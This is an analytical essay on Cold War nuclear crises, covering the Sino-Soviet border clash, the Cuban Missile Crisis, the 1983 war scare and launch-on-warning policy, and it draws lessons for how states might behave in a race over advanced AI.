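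Historians still don't know how seriously the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China. Burr (2001), introducing the declassified American record, leaves open whether Davydov was trying to intimidate China, testing the reaction to a real plan, or both. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in a controversial memoir that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons against China and that others resisted. The State Department put the chance of a Soviet strike at less than even, because it thought the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, China would rebuild, and the result might be a long or even all-out war. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took the danger more seriously and doubted that the Soviets would ask such a question lightly.

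China dismissed the radio threats until the CIA director told reporters on 27 August that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments about a strike. Chinese leaders agreed to talks, but then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Gerson finds little reliable evidence behind this fear. In mid-October Mao and other leaders left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert, the only time it has done so. The crisis ended when border negotiations opened that month, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that a conclusive settlement took more than another decade.

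Gerson counts this as a rare case in which nuclear threats forced an opponent to do something. The threats led to a meeting about the border, but China kept its bombs and went on building more.

### What held them back

Moral objections are the weakest explanation for why nuclear powers didn't attack their rivals. They were prominent in 1950, and the US Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, raised them again in 1954. But US officials in 1963 and 1964 worried mostly about how an attack would look. Robert Johnson ruled out attacking without a political justification because it would be "too costly politically". Moral objections don't appear in what is known of the Soviet debate, although the record is thin.

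The argument that an attack would fail militarily comes up in all three cases, but it cannot fully explain the restraint. Between 1950 and 1954 the American arsenal grew from about 300 weapons to about 1,700, which greatly weakened the argument that atomic bombs could not defeat the Soviet Union. Yet Eisenhower rejected preventive war more firmly than Truman had. He thought victory would be worthless, so his objection did not depend on doubting that America could win.

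Fear of a wider war discouraged attacks more consistently. In 1950 the fear was for Western Europe. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether a strike led to escalation or a quick Chinese retreat. Moscow refused to cooperate, which permanently weakened the case for a strike. In 1969 the fear was of an endless land war with China, the world's most populous country. China encouraged this fear. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, told a Pakistani official that China would answer an attack with a war that would "know no boundaries", and the remark reached Kissinger.

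The United States let China test its first bomb in 1964, probably mainly because officials believed the shift in power was tolerable. Kennedy and President Johnson faced similar military facts and shared some advisers, yet Kennedy kept asking for ways to stop the bomb and Johnson let it happen. The official view of the threat had changed between them. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Johnson was also running for election as the candidate of peace, and Kennedy died before Robert Johnson had finished his study of a strike.

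### If the shift looked permanent and total

Leaders who expected a rival's AI to dominate them permanently could not assume that they would learn to live with it, and that would remove much of the restraint seen in 1964. Robert Johnson judged that too little was at stake to justify an attack. The same reasoning could favour an attack if the state's independence were at stake.

Moral objections to starting a war would probably weaken as well. In his letter, Eisenhower had already described starting one as a possible duty to future generations. The National Security Council called a surprise attack repugnant, but in the same paper it predicted that many Americans might come to favour one in desperation if the United States withdrew into isolation and let the Soviet Union dominate Eurasia.

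It is harder to judge whether attacking a rival's AI project would be futile. A delay of four or five years was worth little to the United States in 1964, because it already had the bomb and no good plan for using the time. A state six months behind in AI could do a great deal in six months, and could even take the lead. A close second might therefore think an attack worthwhile even if its effects were temporary, and none of these cases shows how a state would respond to that temptation. However, Robert Johnson observed that a lasting setback would require destroying China's research facilities and probably killing its scientists, and that aerial photographs could not even identify the facilities. A lasting setback to an AI project would be even harder to achieve.

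Of the reasons for restraint, fear of war is the most likely to apply to an AI race, and it should be stronger than it was in any of the three cases. The Soviet Union of 1950 had few bombs and poor means of delivering them to America. China had no bombs in early 1964, and in 1969 it had no missile that could reach Moscow. Today, the United States or China could destroy a state lagging in AI that attacked it. Fear of war would weaken only if leaders believed they faced destruction or conquest anyway.

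A more basic flaw in the comparison is that the state considering an attack was the stronger one each time, and it would still have its own nuclear deterrent after the rival caught up. The restraint of Eisenhower and Johnson is good evidence about how leaders react when a rival stops being helpless, but much weaker evidence about how they react when they expect to become helpless themselves.

China in 1969 is the closest match to a state lagging in AI, because it had a small, vulnerable arsenal and a much stronger enemy that seemed to be planning to destroy it. China did not strike first. It negotiated, moved its leaders to safety, and put its missiles on alert. It had little confidence in its nuclear weapons, so it relied mainly on its huge population and the threat of a long conventional war. A state whose rival led in AI might not be able to rely on that threat, because the AI that endangered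 its missiles could also make its army useless.

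## The Cuban Missile Crisis as a fight over a sudden shift in the balance

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 probably brought the world closer to nuclear war than any other event, and it grew out of each side's attempt to avoid losing ground. The Soviet Union secretly sent missiles to Cuba partly because it had fallen far behind the United States in long-range weapons. Kennedy then risked war to get them out before they were ready to fire. The change in the balance he faced was arguably smaller than those Eisenhower accepted in 1954 and Lyndon Johnson accepted in 1964, when each let a rival's weapons programme go ahead.

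### A missile gap in the other direction

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind in advanced technology. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023), Morgan lists this fear among the reasons the later crisis was so dangerous. Kennedy emphasized a supposed "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. Once in office, he tripled the rate at which the country built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

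There was no such gap, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the kind that could reach America from Soviet soil. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972), the administration said so publicly in late 1961 but kept building as a hedge against future Soviet production.

Now the Soviet government faced a real gap. Its ICBMs were few, unprotected and slow to launch, and the Americans knew where they were. When Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, advertised American superiority in a speech that autumn, the Soviet defense minister accused the United States of preparing a surprise attack. In June 1962 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at military targets and spare cities. To Soviet leaders this sounded like a plan to destroy their missiles on the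 ground.

Catching up with new ICBMs would have been slow and very expensive. But the Soviet Union already had about 500 shorter-range missiles, and Khrushchev could close part of the gap within months by moving some of them to Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. Kahan and Long think this was the main motive, and *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), a CIA reconstruction of the decision, reaches the same conclusion. Khrushchev also wanted to gain leverage over Berlin and to deter an American invasion of Cuba, which the United States had attempted with Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Georgy Kornienko, a former Soviet deputy foreign minister, told a conference covered in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that Khrushchev expected the missiles to change the nuclear balance, but not significantly.

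The CIA analysts attributed the decision mainly to wishful thinking. Khrushchev had seen Kennedy accept setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos, and expected him to accept the missiles too. If Kennedy didn't, the Soviet Union could withdraw them. Khrushchev seems to have missed that the more he stood to gain, the harder the United States would try to stop him.

The mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles had helped to put the Soviets behind, and they then alarmed the Americans by placing missiles in Cuba to catch up. Governments in an AI race could repeat this pattern. Better intelligence eventually disproved the missile gap, but a mistaken belief in an AI gap could last longer, because a rival's models are harder to count than its missiles.

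### What the missiles added

Garthoff, a State Department specialist on the Soviet bloc, wrote *The Military Significance of the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba* on 27 October, at the height of the crisis. He counted 24 launchers in Cuba for medium-range missiles and 12 or 16 for intermediate-range missiles, which could fly about twice as far. He put the number of ICBM launchers in the Soviet Union at 75. On these figures, the missiles in Cuba would increase the first salvo that the Soviet Union could fire at the United States by over 40 percent.

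The missiles also threatened the American bombers. About 40 percent of the bomber force was within reach of the medium-range missiles, and the United States had no early-warning radar facing south. Garthoff estimated that once the bases were complete, a surprise attack would leave about 30 percent fewer American weapons able to retaliate than it would have without the bases, and that only about 15 percent of the original force would survive. That would still be about 210 weapons, based on the 1,422 that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had ready on 19 October, before the alert. Garthoff thought the change very unlikely to tempt the Soviet Union into war.

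Later research changed most of the numbers. The table compares American estimates at the time with the figures in Norris (2012), *The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| | American estimate in October 1962 | Later count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet ICBMs | 75 launchers | 42 missiles |
| Medium-range launchers in Cuba | 24 | 24 |
| Medium-range launchers ready to fire | 20 (27 October) | 6 to 8 (28 October) |
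| Intermediate-range launchers in Cuba | 12 or 16, all unfinished | none arrived |
| Nuclear warheads in Cuba | none confirmed | 158 |
| Soviet troops in Cuba | about 10,000 | 41,902 |

The Soviet Union had only 42 ICBMs at home, so a finished force of 40 launchers in Cuba would have nearly doubled the number of missiles it could fire at the United States in one salvo. But only six to eight launchers were ready when the crisis ended, which added just 14 to 19 percent. The United States had a much larger advantage in total nuclear weapons. Norris estimates that it could have used about 3,500 against the Soviet Union, which had about 300 that might have reached America. Most of these were on bombers that American and Canadian air defences would probably have shot down.

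### A military change or a political one

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He gathered about 15 advisers, later known as the ExComm. That evening Bundy, the national security adviser, asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. In the JFK Library's transcript, *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996), McNamara replies that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him "substantially", but he thought "not at all". General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the chiefs, conceded that these were just a few more missiles aimed at the United States. But he thought they could become an important reinforcement, and he had no idea how many more would come.

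Kennedy's view was closer to McNamara's. He said the Soviets could already blow up the United States, and that it made little difference where the missile came from. But he worried that once enough missiles were ready, attacking them would be too much of a gamble, and the Soviets could then bring in more and start putting pressure on Berlin. He had also publicly warned in September against putting such missiles in Cuba. He joked that he should have said he didn't care, but after that warning, he thought doing nothing would add to the danger.

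Even Garthoff gave two different assessments on the same day. In his memorandum on the bases, he described a serious weakening of the American deterrent. In another, which a colleague sent to the Pentagon as the *Memorandum from Kitchen to Nitze, October 27*, he wrote that the Soviet gain would not seriously affect the strategic balance and that its value lay in negotiations.

McNamara was right about the missiles already in Cuba, because they could not have protected the Soviet Union from devastating retaliation. The chiefs had a better case about the missiles that might follow. Garthoff saw no reason why the Soviets could not add enough launchers to threaten the whole balance if nobody stopped them.

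### The race to act before the missiles were ready

On the first morning, McNamara asked the group to accept that any air strike must come before the missiles became operational. After that, he said, nobody could promise to destroy them all before the Soviets launched some. Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that firing the missiles would mean general nuclear war, a much bigger decision for the Soviet government than whether to save them from an air raid. McNamara answered that nobody knew how well Moscow controlled the warheads. The JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996) records their exchange. By that evening, the CIA estimated that all the missiles could be ready within two weeks.

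The deadline made diplomacy look dangerous. Warning Khrushchev would give away the surprise of an attack and give the missile crews time to hide their launchers under trees or prepare to fire. McNamara thought a purely political approach would almost rule out force later, because the missiles would be ready by the time diplomacy failed.

The chiefs opposed hitting only the missiles. They wanted to bomb airfields, aircraft and air defences as well, with 700 to 1,000 flights a day for five days. An invasion might follow, and Taylor told Kennedy that the plan called for a quarter of a million Americans. McNamara thought any attack would almost certainly bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world.

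A naval blockade could stop further deliveries but would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. McNamara came to favour it anyway. In JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), the first disadvantage he listed was that a blockade would take a long time to get rid of the missiles. He also cited an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to get their ships through the blockade.

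According to McNamara's later account in Arms Control Today, most advisers still preferred an attack when Kennedy held a final review. Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have led the bombing, whether he could destroy every missile. Sweeney said he could not rule out that one or two would survive and still be able to fire. Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a "quarantine". He announced it on television on 22 October and put it into effect two days later.

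Sweeney could not promise Kennedy that f, the chance of failure in the earlier calculation, was zero, and failure might have meant a nuclear explosion over an American city.

By 27 October the deadline had largely passed. Garthoff believed that 20 of the 24 medium-range launchers were fully operational, which by McNamara's original rule was a strong argument against an air strike. Yet the chiefs recommended one for 29 October, with an invasion a week later, and McNamara recalled that most of the civilian advisers agreed. They still hoped to strike before all the sites were ready and before the nuclear warheads arrived, but the first warheads had arrived on 4 October. McNamara had proposed the deadline to stop the United States from attacking too late, but it mostly added to the pressure to attack.

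### Alerts, and the dangers nobody in Washington knew about

As Kennedy began his television address, American forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3, on a scale from 5 (peacetime) to 1 (war). On 24 October SAC went to DEFCON 2. Its commander, General Thomas Power, decided on his own to address his forces over an uncoded channel so that the Soviets would hear how ready they were. SAC increased its daily flights of nuclear-armed B-52 bombers from 12 to 66 and scattered 183 smaller bombers among 32 locations. By 4 November it had 2,952 weapons ready, about twice as many as before the crisis.

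Kahan and Long describe these as prudent steps to protect America's ability to retaliate, but a Soviet officer could just as easily have seen them as preparation for a first strike. On 26 October the Air Force also launched a test missile from Vandenberg, a base in California where it was readying other missiles for war.

American officials did not know that 98 of the warheads in Cuba were for battlefield rockets, short-range cruise missiles and light bombers, most of them suited to fighting off an invasion. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, ever had permission to use them without Moscow's approval. Moscow forbade this during the crisis but probably had no technical means of stopping his officers. Nikolai Leonov, a former KGB official, recalled that a commander of coastal defences in Cuba had told him he would not have let American paratroopers destroy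 his nuclear weapons unused.

The crisis was also dangerous at sea. On 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) recounts that its captain thought war had started and ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer whose consent the captain needed, refused. Only one of the brigade's four submarines had Arkhipov aboard. Kennedy had agreed to the depth charges knowing they might lead to a fight with a submarine. McNamara did not learn until about 2001 how close that fight might have come to nuclear war.

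That same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Khrushchev's orders, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Fidel Castro had warned in a message that an American attack was imminent, and according to Leonov he urged the Soviet Union to destroy the United States if it invaded. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to avoid war, and much of the chance of war (e in the earlier calculation) therefore came from people they did not fully control.

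### The trade

In a letter on 26 October, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second message the next day also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The 15 Jupiters stood in the open, and a sniper's bullet could have disabled one. Kennedy told his advisers that any rational person would consider this a fair trade. Bundy warned that allies would stop trusting American promises. Garthoff also wanted to refuse, because he thought a failed Soviet gamble should end in defeat, without a concession.

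Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told Kennedy that the important thing for Khrushchev was being able to say he had saved Cuba. Kennedy replied publicly to Khrushchev's first letter and sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador. Robert Kennedy said that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles, or it would remove them itself. He also promised privately that the Jupiters would leave Turkey once the crisis was over. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw his missiles, and the United States removed the Jupiters the following April.

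Kennedy did not tell even his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, about the promise. Bundy later admitted that the secrecy had misled colleagues and successors into thinking that standing firm had been enough. The promise did not stay secret for long. Kahan and Long discussed it in 1972, but they treated it as a late gesture to help Khrushchev save face.

### Fear of decline

The political scientist Dale Copeland built a general theory of war around the kind of fear that Kennedy expressed. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argues that how quickly the balance is changing matters more than how much power each state has. A strong state that expects to decline steeply becomes more willing to take risks. It may not want war, but it can adopt a hard line that makes accidental escalation more likely, because it considers decline worse. Copeland applies this to 1962, when the United States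 risked escalation to avoid a sudden loss. Powell's model also fits the crisis, since it allows for smaller but risky steps such as a blockade.

Kennedy's prediction that more missiles would follow supports Copeland's theory. McNamara's view is a problem for it, because he thought the balance had not changed and still wanted the missiles out. Kahan and Long raise a more serious one. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built more ICBMs at home instead, the military effect would have been essentially the same, but the administration would almost certainly have been less upset and would have had no good way to stop it. The Soviet Union later reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, and no American president threatened war to prevent it. The missiles' location, the Soviet lies about them and Kennedy's ability to do something about them seem to have mattered at least as much as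 the change in the balance.

### Whether American superiority decided the outcome

Scholars also disagree about why Khrushchev gave way. Matthew Kroenig, whose theory Preble and Ruiz mainly argue against, holds that a state expecting to suffer less than its opponent in a nuclear war will accept more risk of one, so the opponent will usually back down first. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary in 1962, later said that American nuclear superiority had been essential. Kahan and Long take the more moderate view that American nuclear forces discouraged the Soviet Union from using its own nuclear weapons, and that American conventional forces around Cuba left it no other way to defend the missiles.

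Preble and Ruiz, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reply that American superiority meant little to Kennedy, who had to make the decision. After the crisis, he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. They point out that Dillon did not know about the secret promise on Turkey. They also argue that American superiority did not affect what happened aboard B-59.

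The argument about Kennedy is convincing, but the theory is also about Khrushchev, and the argument about him has less evidence behind it. He knew that the Soviet Union was far behind, and that probably frightened him. *Some Lessons from Cuba*, a Department of Defense draft from November 1962, offers a clue in the timing of his retreat. Khrushchev held out after Kennedy threatened full nuclear retaliation on 22 October, then retreated six days later, when an American attack with conventional weapons seemed close and the Soviets were sure to lose a battle over Cuba.

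This conclusion suited the Pentagon, which was promoting conventional forces at the time. It is still the best-supported explanation, although one crisis is not enough to separate the effects of nuclear and conventional superiority when the United States had both. Nuclear superiority had not stopped the Soviet Union from sending the missiles.

If Kennedy was telling McNamara the truth, about two dozen vulnerable missiles could deter a president who had thousands of weapons. A state that fell behind in AI might therefore need only a few surviving weapons to make a leading state hesitate. But the lagging state might doubt that its rival's leaders would be as cautious as Kennedy.

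### How closely an AI race would resemble it

In 1962 the Soviet Union was the lagging state, and it tried to catch up through a shortcut that it kept hidden. A government that fell behind in AI might do something similar with nuclear weapons it already had, for example by secretly moving some closer to its rival. The leading state could then feel that it had to react immediately, and the AI race would have led to a crisis over missiles.

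American behavior in the crisis is a weaker guide to what a lagging state would do. Kennedy was defending a large lead, had overwhelming forces nearby, and was trying to remove weapons from a third country. A rival's main AI project would probably be on its own territory, like the Soviet ICBMs that the United States never tried to stop by force. To interfere, a lagging state would have to threaten or attack the rival's homeland, probably without a local advantage.

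Kennedy also had photographs. McNamara spent the first day trying to prove that they did not show medium-range missiles, and gave up. American diplomats could show them to other governments, and the Organization of American States unanimously backed Kennedy's response. Yet even with the launchers in plain view, American analysts missed the warheads and most of the troops. Photographs of a data center would prove far less, so a government lagging in AI would have to persuade itself and its allies with much poorer evidence.

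The Cuban deadline came from physical work that analysts could watch and roughly date. AI development may have no comparable moment. An intelligence explosion could create one, but outsiders might not know whether it was two weeks or two years away, or had already begun. Without an agreed date, a government would feel less pressure to attack on a particular day. But it could also repeatedly persuade itself that the last chance was about to pass, as some of Kennedy's advisers did when they kept hoping to strike before the warheads arrived.

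The Soviet Union could easily reverse its deployment by shipping the missiles home, and the balance then returned to roughly what it had been that summer. A state with an AI lead can switch off a training run or hand over chips, but it cannot return what its researchers have learned, and an inspector could not be sure that it had deleted every copy of a model. There would also be no obvious equivalent of the Jupiters. Kennedy gave up missiles that his own government considered obsolete, whereas a lagging state would be asking its rival to give up, or at least slow down, its most valuable technology.

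A face-saving exit might be easier to arrange than in 1962. Khrushchev could claim that he had saved Cuba, and a government that slowed its AI project could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had done so for safety. Keeping one side of such a bargain secret would be harder, because private companies would have to change their plans and thousands of employees would notice. The lagging state would also want proof that the slowdown was real, whereas Khrushchev only had to wait a few months to see whether the Jupiters were gone.

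## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and launch on warning today

Kennedy had nearly two weeks to deal with the missiles in Cuba, but by the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared an attack that would give them only minutes to respond. They had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, yet they worried that American technology would soon make it possible to destroy their forces, or kill the leaders themselves, before they could retaliate. A state falling behind in AI could have the same worry even while its arsenal was intact.

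### How doubt changes a nuclear force

When its sensors indicate an attack, a government that trusts its second-strike capability can wait to see whether anything explodes. If it loses that trust, it can protect itself in several ways, all of which make an accident or a misunderstanding more likely.

A state's simplest option is to disperse its missile trucks, submarines and bombers, but they cannot stay out for long. Crews get tired, and submarines that sail together run short of supplies at the same time. A state that disperses early in a crisis may have fewer submarines at sea a month later than if it had done nothing, so its leaders may feel they have to act before then.

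The state can also raise its alert level. Crews stay at their posts, technicians fit warheads to missiles, and the time between an order and a launch falls from hours or days to minutes, which leaves less time for anyone to notice a mistake.

If leaders fear that an attack will kill them before they can give an order, they can let officers fire without one in certain circumstances. Eisenhower gave some American commanders this kind of authority in the late 1950s, in case an attack cut them off from the president. Like Britain's letters of last resort, such authority makes retaliation more certain but raises the risk of a launch by mistake.

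Launch on warning follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a state has 100 missiles in silos and expects an attack to destroy 95 of them. If it waits, it can retaliate with five. If it fires as soon as its sensors report the attack, it can use all 100, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. A state with several submarines it trusts to retaliate gains much less by firing early.

### Pershing II and Star Wars

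In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, including 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany, unless arms talks made them unnecessary. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* gives the Pershing II's flight time to Moscow as five to six minutes. American officials said the missile's range was only about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its bases, but Soviet planners did not believe them. They feared a decapitating strike, one that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation.

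In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, which critics called Star Wars. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said within days that it was an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. But a group of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov concluded that countermeasures could defeat the shield at a small fraction of its cost. Even so, in October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, gave up a sweeping disarmament deal at Reykjavik because Reagan would not confine the programme to the laboratory. The following year Gorbachev dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and the resulting treaty abolished the Pershing II.

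The Soviet government took about four years to stop treating the shield as an obstacle to every agreement, even though its own experts had given it good reasons early on to stay calm.

### The search for signs of attack

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the United States was preparing such an attack. Much of what is known about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published history of American foreign policy summarizes his account. His colleagues in London ignored the requests until they realized that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent reports that he later thought might have added to Moscow's alarm. He never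 believed in the threat himself.

RYAN also had a computer model, which *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes as primitive. It combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power. Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, doubted that the Soviets could make such a system work.

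The KGB used a measure of Soviet decline relative to the United States to help predict an attack. According to Gordievsky, Soviet leaders believed that the United States was gaining a strategic advantage, and that this made it likely to use nuclear weapons much earlier in a crisis, or even without one. A state lagging in AI could likewise treat each new sign of its rival's lead as evidence that the rival intended to attack.

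### The false alarm of 26 September

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a command bunker near Moscow, judged this to be a false alarm. He did not expect the Americans to start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He later called his decision a fifty-fifty guess. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

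The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits Petrov with keeping the alarm from his superiors. In later interviews, he said he had phoned them and reported a malfunction. His decision mattered in either version, but others could still have stopped a launch. Andropov or a successor would have had to order one, and nobody knows what the radar operators and generals in between would have told the leader.

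### Able Archer

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the script, in which proxy conflicts in Yemen, Syria and Iran draw in the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fall to Moscow.

New parts of the exercise included moving staff to alternate war headquarters and trying out new procedures for releasing weapons. In the larger series of exercises before it, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. Jones and colleagues add that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

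The Soviet reaction was larger than in previous years. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, described it in a 1989 memorandum that the *Editorial Note* reproduces. On 2 November Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment complied, the order covered at least 108 aircraft. An American intelligence report a month later said that another Soviet air force had prepared for "immediate use of nuclear weapons". Jones and colleagues also describe more than 36 Soviet reconnaissance flights and the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to military units.

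Perroots learned of the first order on 5 November. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert level, Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify it. He did not know that RYAN's analysts expected a real attack to begin from the simulated alert stage the exercise had reached. He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the rest. An American alert would have been the kind of sign Soviet intelligence officers were looking for.

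### How afraid Moscow was

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secret files, reviewed hundreds of documents, conducted more than 75 interviews and concluded that the Soviet fear of a NATO attack had been real. It thought that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt an attack or to counterattack, and that American intelligence had told the president too little about the danger. The board gave weight to measures that disrupted the Soviet economy, because these were less likely to be a bluff. In 1984, for example, the Soviet army kept back the trucks it usually sent to help with the harvest, which it had last done before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

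American intelligence estimates in May and August 1984 dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. A later CIA review pointed out that some air units had gone on high alert but no other Soviet strategic forces had. Gordievsky, the main witness to Soviet fear, knew nothing about the air alert and thought RYAN might have been a political ploy. The Defense Intelligence Agency attributed most of the Soviet measures to unstable leadership in Moscow, where Andropov needed the army's support. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly. The State Department's historians consider the reason for the Soviet reaction unclear.

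During the air alert, Soviet air commanders were probably taking real precautions against an attack that the country's top leaders did not expect that week. The alert is unlikely to have been propaganda, because the Soviet Union hid it. Soviet aircraft had been grounded for about a week before American satellite photographs raised any concern, and a government trying to frighten the West would have wanted people to notice. The public evidence does not establish the board's claim about pre-emption, however, since an armed aircraft waiting on a runway is as ready to retaliate as to strike first.

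In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought that Soviet leaders were not especially nervous about immediate war but were very nervous about "a decisive shift in the balance of military power" in five to ten years. A state lagging in an AI race might well feel the same. The events of 1983 suggest that its forces could be on edge for years even if its leaders saw no attack coming.

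Reagan came to a similar view a week after the exercise. He wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. In June 1984, after reading a CIA summary of Soviet actions, he called it "really scary".

### An illustrative false alarm

Whether an alarm is believable depends partly on what leaders expected before it sounded. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 1 in 500 chance of a false alarm on a given day. If leaders put the chance of an attack that day at p, the chance that an alarm is real is

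0.99p / (0.99p + 0.002(1 − p))

If p is 1 in 1,000, an alarm is right 33 percent of the time. If p is 1 in 100, leaders would judge it right 83 percent of the time. The last column of the table adds a radar that detects nothing. The radar has the same error rates as the first system, and its errors are independent of the first system's.

| Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real | The same, if the radar sees nothing |
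| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 36% |

A 1 in 1,000 daily chance of attack is already very high, because it would add up to about 31 percent over a year. On the table's numbers, Petrov's fifty-fifty guess would fit a daily chance of about 1 in 500. In ordinary times leaders should be near the top of the table, where almost every alarm is false. In January 1995, when relations with the West were good, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did nothing.

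Fear of a rival's AI breakthrough would move leaders down the table without any change in the sensors. A lagging state might believe that its rival had just found a way to destroy its missiles, or that its rival expected a desperate attack and meant to strike first. That fear could be irrational, since a state that expects to win the race has good reason to avoid war and wait. But the KGB had assumed that a big enough American lead was dangerous in itself.

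The decision also depends on what leaders would gain by firing early. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, G the gain from firing before a real attack lands rather than after it, and L the loss from starting a war over a false alarm. Firing on warning pays when

q > L / (L + G)

Let q be the probability that an attack is real, G the gain from firing before a real attack lands, and L the loss from firing on a false alarm. If most of the state's weapons would survive an attack, G is close to zero and almost no alarm would justify firing. If L is three times G, leaders should fire when q exceeds 75 percent, so they would wait at 33 percent and fire at 83 percent. An AI breakthrough that seemed to threaten the state's missiles would raise both q and G.

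L should be far more than three times G, because a country under real attack will be devastated whether or not it fires, while a country facing a false alarm could lose everything by firing. If L is 20 times G, the threshold is about 95 percent, so 83 percent is not enough. Leaders who had thought this through in advance would almost always wait, but an exhausted leader with a few minutes to decide might not.

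The last column shows how much a short wait for radar can help. At 1 in 100, if the radar detects nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls from 83 percent to 5 percent. Missiles based close to their targets leave less time for this check. The check is also less useful if leaders suspect that the rival's AI has broken into their warning network, because the enemy might have switched the radar off.

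### Perimeter

In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if the country's leaders were dead. It made firing early less necessary. In a crisis, the high command would switch it on. A small group of officers in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with their superiors and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions. If both were true, they could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the government did not adopt it.

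A leader who trusted Perimeter could ignore an uncertain alarm, because the leader's death would not prevent retaliation. In the formula above, Perimeter reduces G. However, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American decapitating strike. It also could not ensure retaliation if the missiles were destroyed. It depends on sensors and communication links, which a state worried about a rival's AI might no longer trust.

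### Who might launch on warning now

The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos, ready to fire within minutes of an order. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites would detect its hot exhaust within about a minute. Radars would then have to confirm the attack, and officers would have to assess it and reach the president, who might have less than ten minutes to decide. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy said that the United States can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so. This policy is possible because roughly half of the country's deployed warheads are on submarines.

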